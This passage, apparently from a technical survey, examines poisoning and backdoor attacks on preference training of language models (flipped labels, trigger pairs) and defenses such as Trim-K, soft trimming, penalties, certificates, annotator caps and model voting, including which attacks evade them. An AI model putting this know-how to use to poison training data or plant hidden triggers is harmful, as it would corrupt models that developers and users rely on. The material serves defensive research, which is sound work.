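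The study measured the ranking on training pairs and the output on new prompts, so some of the gap may come from memorized pairs. It doesn't separate this cause from the other. For tests of robust losses, the gap means that accuracy on preference pairs can overstate how far an attack has changed a model's behavior. Even so, 30 percent of a chatbot's answers on a topic is a large effect.

### How fast models learn a trigger

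The result in the log-linear example depended on whether a model learns the general pattern or the trigger first. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with nine different attacks. With every attack, the average training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the nine attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell faster when the attack was stronger or when more images were poisoned. Their explanation is that a link between one pattern and one class is easier to learn than the real task.

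If preference data behaves the same way, losses that give less weight to improbable labels would protect the trigger. Suppose that early in training a trigger pair has a margin of 2 under its recorded label and a difficult clean pair has a margin of −1. Plain DPO gives the clean pair 6.1 times the weight of the trigger pair. The ratio is 3.5 under Hölder-DPO at its default setting, 1.9 under the sigmoid loss, and 0.6 under Dr. DPO at τ = 0.5, where the trigger pair has more influence than the clean one. Methods that remove the least probable pairs would have the same problem.

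Li and colleagues treated the examples with the lowest loss as suspect, the reverse of the usual approach to noisy labels. But they warned that a simple loss cutoff fails because some poisoned images keep a high loss, some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images, and many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also found that most of the samples with the lowest loss were poisoned, but that some clean samples had losses similar to those of poisoned ones.

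In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks on image classifiers, the loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In some cases with a simple attack called BadNets, it fell more slowly, but the backdoor still worked at the end of training.

Pretrained language models seem to be a more general exception. *Setting the Trap* (2023) describes pretrained models that first learned only the intended task and picked up the backdoor later, when they began to overfit. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) reports the same order for models that write code, in which trigger features had little effect early in training and became part of the model after a critical point.

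Poisoned examples can be learned late and still be the easiest to fit by the end of training. Wu and colleagues found that after two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, poisoned answers had a lower loss than clean answers in almost every comparison, on all three tasks they tried. The poisoned answers were often short and alike, such as a refusal or a fixed label, which makes a low loss easier to reach. A filter based on the final loss is therefore of little use for identifying which pairs a discounting loss would have suppressed earlier in training.

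### The same measurement on preference pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues come closest to this measurement for DPO with swapped labels. They trained Mistral with 5 percent of the pairs poisoned. Removing the 10 percent of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, whether those were selected at random, by margin or by gradient. Removing the 10 percent with the lowest loss caught 60 percent of the poisoned pairs selected by margin but did not work well on the other two kinds.

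The pairs selected by margin initially contradicted the clean model most, but many ended up among the easiest in the dataset. A loss that discounts improbable labels could therefore reduce their influence only before the model learns the trigger. The measurement describes a trained model, so it doesn't show how long that takes.

Responses generated after different numbers of epochs give an indirect estimate of when the flips take effect. With 4 percent of pairs selected and flipped, Llama 2's harmfulness rating was 4.18 after two epochs and 4.24 after five. With 0.5 percent, it rose from 2.09 to 3.42 over the same epochs. The smaller budget thus took effect later, as in the log-linear example. However, output can lag behind a learned preference, as the attack on opinions about AI showed.

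*DPOison-VL* (2026) tracked margins during DPO in models that answer questions about images. It compared poisoned pairs with high scores for predicted effectiveness to random and low-scoring ones. The high-scoring pairs lowered the margin on the attacker's target the most throughout training, bringing it close to zero after two epochs. These pairs contained crafted text instead of flipped labels, and the experiment tracked the margin on the target, not the loss on the poisoned pairs.

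The timing suggests that a discounting loss is most likely to work against a small number of trigger pairs in a short training run, and unlikely to work against several percent of selected pairs. Jian and Yang compared Dr. DPO with other losses on language models, but their flips had no trigger. Their own loss, TPO, can also give more weight to whichever predefined group of pairs has the highest loss. If the trigger pairs formed such a group and the model learned them slowly, this step would give the poisoned pairs more weight.

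## Trimming, regularization and certificates against a limited number of flips

A developer who can't tell which labels an adversary flipped can still assume that at most K were. In their paper on defending DPO, Yang and colleagues designed two ways of trimming a dataset that assume little beyond this limit. The methods' guarantees cover every set of up to K flips, including the set an adversary would choose after studying the defense.

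### Trim-K

Yang and colleagues score each pair by the length of βv, the fixed change that its flip makes to the gradient of a log-linear policy:

s = β‖v‖

Flipping the label turns v into −v, which has the same length, so an adversary can't change the scores or the ranking this way.

Trim-K drops the K pairs with the highest scores and trains plain DPO on the rest, without trying to find the flipped pairs. Its guarantee compares the gradient on the trimmed, poisoned data with the gradient of plain DPO on the full clean dataset of N pairs. The two differ by at most

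D + Kδ / (N − K)

D is the bias from discarding clean data. It measures how far the average clean gradient of the remaining pairs can lie from the average over all pairs, and it is present even if nobody flipped a label. The other term accounts for flips that survive trimming. In the worst case all K flips survive. Each one moves the gradient by at most δ, the highest score left after trimming, and the average is over N − K pairs.

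Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and K is 10. Ten pairs have a score of 2 and the others have a score of 0.2. Without a defense, ten flips can shift the average gradient by 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.020. After the ten high-scoring pairs are trimmed, ten flips can shift it by 10 × 0.2 / 990 ≈ 0.002.

The bias from trimming can cancel this gain. Yang and colleagues prove that D is at most (Kδ + S) / N, where S is the sum of the K highest scores. In the example this limit is 0.022, which brings the total to 0.024, compared with 0.020 without a defense. Trim-K's bound is worse than plain DPO's for any scores, because K flips can move plain DPO's average gradient by at most S / N, and Trim-K's bound adds two further terms to that. Trimming has the better guarantee only if the gradients of the discarded pairs point in roughly the same direction as the rest, so that D is far below its limit. The defender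 can't verify this without clean labels.

Trimming also works only if the scores fall off steeply. In the toy dataset about a phone brand, 40 of the 100 pairs share the highest score. Dropping 12 of them leaves 28, so an attacker with 12 flips can do about as much damage as before.

### From gradients to policies

A small gradient error can add up over many steps. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the loss is flat, so a constant error pushes the weights farther from the clean ones at every step, without limit. They therefore assume that training stays within some distance R of the reference policy, where the loss has a curvature of at least μ. The final weights are then within (D + Kδ / (N − K)) / μ of the clean ones, however long training lasts. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of this bound.

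The bound on KL distance computed from the change in weights is very loose. In one experiment, trimming clean data moved the weights by 8.25, which gives a bound of 34, but the measured KL distance was 0.018.

The curvature μ is the smallest over all directions, so it depends on the feature that the fewest pairs cover. The household task from earlier had 200 of the 10,000 pairs and 100 chosen flips. If the task has its own feature of length 1, the curvature along that feature is at most 0.0018. The 100 flips shift the average gradient by 0.01, and dividing this shift by the curvature gives a possible change of at least 5.6 in the margin. A change of 2.2 is enough to reverse the preference, so the guarantee doesn't protect this task.

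### Soft trimming and a penalty

Soft trimming keeps every pair but gives the K highest-scoring ones less weight. The pair with the r-th highest score gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ)

where τ is a temperature. With the experiment's settings, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair keeps a weight of 0.09 and the pair at the cutoff almost 1. The total weight lost equals that of about 29,800 pairs, compared with 48,000 under Trim-K. An adversary who knows the rule would probably prefer pairs near the cutoff, which have high scores and nearly full weight.

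Either method can be combined with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference weights. If the guarantee without the penalty is a distance of G from the clean weights, the guarantee with it is

(μG + λR) / (μ + λ)

This bound is a weighted average of G and R. A strong penalty brings it close to R, but a developer could ensure a distance of at most R by not training, since the clean weights are within R of the reference. The penalty improves the bound only when G is larger than R.

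### Results at a 30 percent flip rate

Yang and colleagues tested these defenses in the experiment described earlier, on 160,000 Reddit pairs. The table gives the KL distance from the clean policy, with λ = 0.001. The defender set K to 0 when there were no flips and to the true number of flips, 48,000, otherwise.

| Defense | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
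| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best against the highest-impact flips because that attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K drops. The remaining bias comes from discarding clean data, and trimming a clean dataset with the same K gives the same value, 0.018. An adversary who knew about the defense wouldn't flip those pairs.

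Under the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defense. It removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs. The other 27,768 made up 25 percent of the remaining data, and Trim-K discarded the same number of correct labels. The flips it removed accounted for 59 percent of the attack's total score, so it caught the larger ones. But the score ignores the direction of a flip, and dropping large correct labels also removed data that counteracted the remaining flips.

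The penalty had a much larger effect than trimming here, mostly by keeping the policy near its starting point. Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 from the clean weights, only slightly farther than the reference policy, at 20.

Adding Trim-K to the penalty lowered the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. To check whether the scores mattered, Yang and colleagues dropped the same number of pairs at random from those whose responses had different features. This gave about 0.127, so most of the gain came from the scores. Part of the gain may still be an indirect effect of the penalty, because dropping the pairs with the largest gradients weakens the loss relative to a penalty of fixed strength, which holds the policy closer to the reference. Comparing it with a stronger penalty and no trimming would settle this.

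### Smaller attacks and wrong guesses of K

The penalty does more harm than good when the attack is small. In the tests with 6,000 training pairs and a targeted attack on 5 percent of labels, the penalty alone doubled plain DPO's distance on the Reddit data, to 0.030, and more than doubled it on the Anthropic data, to 0.039, and on UltraFeedback, to 0.023. Adding trimming hardly changed these results. At 10 percent, the penalty left the distance roughly unchanged on the Reddit data and increased it on the other two datasets. At 20 percent, it reduced the distance on all three. Trim-K without the penalty did not beat plain DPO at any of the four flip rates.

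If K is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies. If it is higher, the defender discards more clean data than necessary. On a clean dataset, assuming 48,000 flips resulted in a distance of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for soft trimming.

To see how much a wrong guess matters, Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20 percent and varied the assumed K from 0 to 32 percent of the data:

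| Assumed K | Reddit, Trim-K | Reddit, with penalty | Anthropic, Trim-K | Anthropic, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| 8% | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| 16% | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| 32% | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

Raising K made Trim-K worse, both up to the true value and past it, but with the penalty K made almost no difference. Choosing K by comparing each result with the clean policy on 500 held-out pairs, which a real defender could not do because they have no clean policy, gave K = 0, or no trimming, in eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty.

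### Certificates that no K flips can reach a target

Another approach leaves training alone and proves that some targets are out of reach. In their earlier paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues give two such certificates for log-linear DPO. With g† again the clean gradient at the target model and ε the miss that the attacker tolerates, no set of K flips can succeed if either of these holds:

‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖

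(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² [K + cK(K − 1)]

Here B is the highest score in the dataset, and c is the highest similarity between the directions of any two v vectors, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the βv vectors. This norm is large when many of those vectors are close to parallel.

The condition depends on c because the length of a sum of arrows depends on how closely they align. K arrows of length B have a sum of length B√K if they are all at right angles and BK if they all point the same way. With B = 2 and K = 100, the sum can reach 20 at c = 0, 104 at c = 0.263 and 180 at c = 0.807. The last two values of c are those of the varied and random Reddit subsets described earlier. Since c is the highest similarity between any two pairs, two near-duplicate pairs in a large dataset bring it close to 1, and the certificate is then no better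 than the simple lower bound on flips given earlier.

In the phone example, the attacker has to cancel a gradient of 19.5. The certificate with c rules out attacks with nine or fewer flips, while the one with ‖V‖, which is 12.7, rules out only attacks with one or two. The smallest attack found above used 12 flips, so the certificates don't settle whether 10 or 11 would be enough. As Yang and colleagues point out, the absence of a certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. In this dataset, the certificate with ‖V‖ becomes the stronger one once K exceeds 40.

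A defender has to name a target before using these certificates, and a target that differs from the clean model on only one subject has a short g†. The clean gradient is also unknown after an attack, but the certificates can be applied to the recorded labels instead, because a flip only reverses the sign of a vector and so leaves B, c and ‖V‖ unchanged. If the gradient computed from the recorded labels at some model is too long for K flips to cancel, clean labels can't have produced that model.

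For RLHF reward models with fixed features, the lower bound in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* has a similar use. An untrusted annotator who labels k pairs can't produce a reward model whose bound exceeds k. The paper advises developers to prepare for any reward model whose bound is k or less, although the annotator may be unable to produce some of those too.

### Repeated labels, annotator caps and audits

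Trimming uses only the recorded labels, so it can't tell a successful attack on a subject from an honest difference of opinion. Developers can collect additional information that tells the two apart.

Developers can ask several annotators to label each pair and keep the majority label. Suppose an adversary controls 1 percent of annotators, and the developer assigns three to each pair at random. Where honest annotators agree, the adversary decides a pair only by supplying at least two of its three labels, which happens for 0.03 percent of pairs. If the adversary controls 5 percent of annotators, the share is 0.7 percent. Protection is weaker where honest annotators disagree. If they prefer one response 73 percent of the time, two of them disagree on 39 percent of pairs, and a malicious third label then decides the outcome. Majority voting also exaggerates honest preferences. With three honest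 annotators, a response preferred 73 percent of the time wins the majority label 82 percent of the time.

The method triples the cost of labeling and depends on the majority vote. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* considers training on every label instead. With m labels per pair, the dataset becomes m times as large, so an attacker needs m times as many flips but the same share of the labels. Repeated labels also bring the attacker closer to the paper's idealized attack, in which a label can be partly flipped. The paper doesn't test majority labels.

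The ranking method of Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the redundancy in comparing many responses with one another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C must equal those for A over C. A corrupted comparison breaks this pattern, and their algorithm separates the consistent structure from a sparse set of errors. They report accurate reconstruction of language-model preference data with many missing and corrupted comparisons. Their proof requires much more data, since it allows one corrupted comparison per response only if there are more than 1,024 responses, or over 500,000 pairs when every response is compared with every other.

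A cap on each annotator's share of the labels limits the local flip rate if it applies within each subject. Suppose no annotator can label more than 10 of the 200 pairs about the household task. An annotator who labels ten pairs honestly would favor the safe answer in about nine of them. An adversary needs 81 flips to reverse the majority, so nine of the twenty annotators would have to collude. A cap of 1 percent of the whole dataset would allow 100 labels, enough for one annotator to reverse the majority on that subject alone if annotators can pick their pairs. Caps require more annotators per subject, which is hard where few people are qualified, and they fail if one person can open several accounts.

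Trusted people can also relabel a sample of pairs, which gives a statistical guarantee that honest disagreement weakens. If trusted and ordinary labelers disagree on 25 percent of clean pairs, flipping 1 percent of all labels raises the rate to only 25.5 percent. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 30,000 relabeled pairs, and the developer must know the normal rate of disagreement precisely. Sampling within the attacked subject takes far fewer labels, and ten were nearly enough on the household task, but the developer has to guess the subject. Yang and colleagues don't give their defender trusted labels. The closest they come to testing an audit is using the clean policy to choose K, which supplied much more information than a sample would.

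### Voting between models trained on separate parts

A developer can also split the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. The rule for splitting must not depend on the labels. Each flip then changes at most one model's vote, so K flips can reduce the winning answer's lead by at most 2K. If 101 models vote 81 to 20, the lead is 61, and 30 flips could not have changed the winner.

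This argument makes no assumption about features, curvature or the training method, so it holds for full neural networks, provided that the randomness in training doesn't depend on the labels either. It also extends to generated text if the models vote on each token. K flips affect the same K models at every token, so a response is certified if the lead at each token exceeds 2K.

The amount of data per model limits this approach. Certifying against K flips takes at least 2K + 1 models, so if the adversary can flip a share f of the labels, each model trains on at most about 1 / (2f) pairs. That is 50 pairs at a flip rate of 1 percent and 500 at 0.1 percent, however large the dataset is. The developer also has to run every model to produce each answer. Training doesn't take much more compute, because the parts together are no larger than the original dataset.

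If the developer puts all of an annotator's labels into the same part, the vote's certificate covers a number of malicious annotators instead of a number of flips. A lead of 61 then protects against any 30 annotators, however many labels each reversed. The models may disagree more, though, because each is trained on the preferences of fewer people.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the whole training set many times, trains a classifier on each noisy copy and combines the predictions by voting. If the total size of the trigger patterns in the training data is below a computed limit, the combined prediction provably stays the same. The experiments used images and tabular spam data, not preference data. The limit applies to changes in the inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who only flips labels.

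Weber and colleagues mention concurrent work that certifies against label flips with the same kind of smoothing. A simple version flips each label in each copy of the dataset at random with probability 0.4. One chosen flip can then raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If 1 percent of models trained on such copies vote for the minority answer, nine chosen flips can raise that share to at most about 38 percent, so the majority answer cannot change. With a tenth flip, the bound passes 50 percent and the guarantee no longer holds. The drawback is that every model must learn from data with about 40 percent of its labels flipped.

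### What is unproved for neural networks

The proofs for Trim-K, soft trimming and the K-flip certificates all require a log-linear policy. In a neural network, the effect of a flip on the gradient varies with the weights, so a score computed at the start of training can be wrong later. Recomputing the scores creates another problem, because the weights then depend on the poisoned labels, so an adversary could influence which pairs the defense drops.

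The loss is also no longer convex, so its curvature has no lower bound to guarantee that a small gradient error changes the policy only slightly. The certificates need a gradient for every pair at the target model, and even then they don't rule out that training ends at a different model that behaves the same way.

Yang and colleagues also tried the defenses on their small network, under the 30 percent targeted attack. The results are averages over three seeds:

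| Defense | Scores computed once | Scores recomputed every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.213 | |
| Penalty alone | 0.141 | |
| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Soft trimming | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Trim-K and penalty | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Soft trimming and penalty | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The methods ranked in the same order as for the log-linear policy. Trimming alone did harm, and trimming with the penalty did best. Recomputing the scores helped only a little, raising the share of flipped pairs that Trim-K caught from 41 to 44 percent. The network's input features stayed frozen, so the test doesn't cover ordinary DPO, in which an attack can also change those features.
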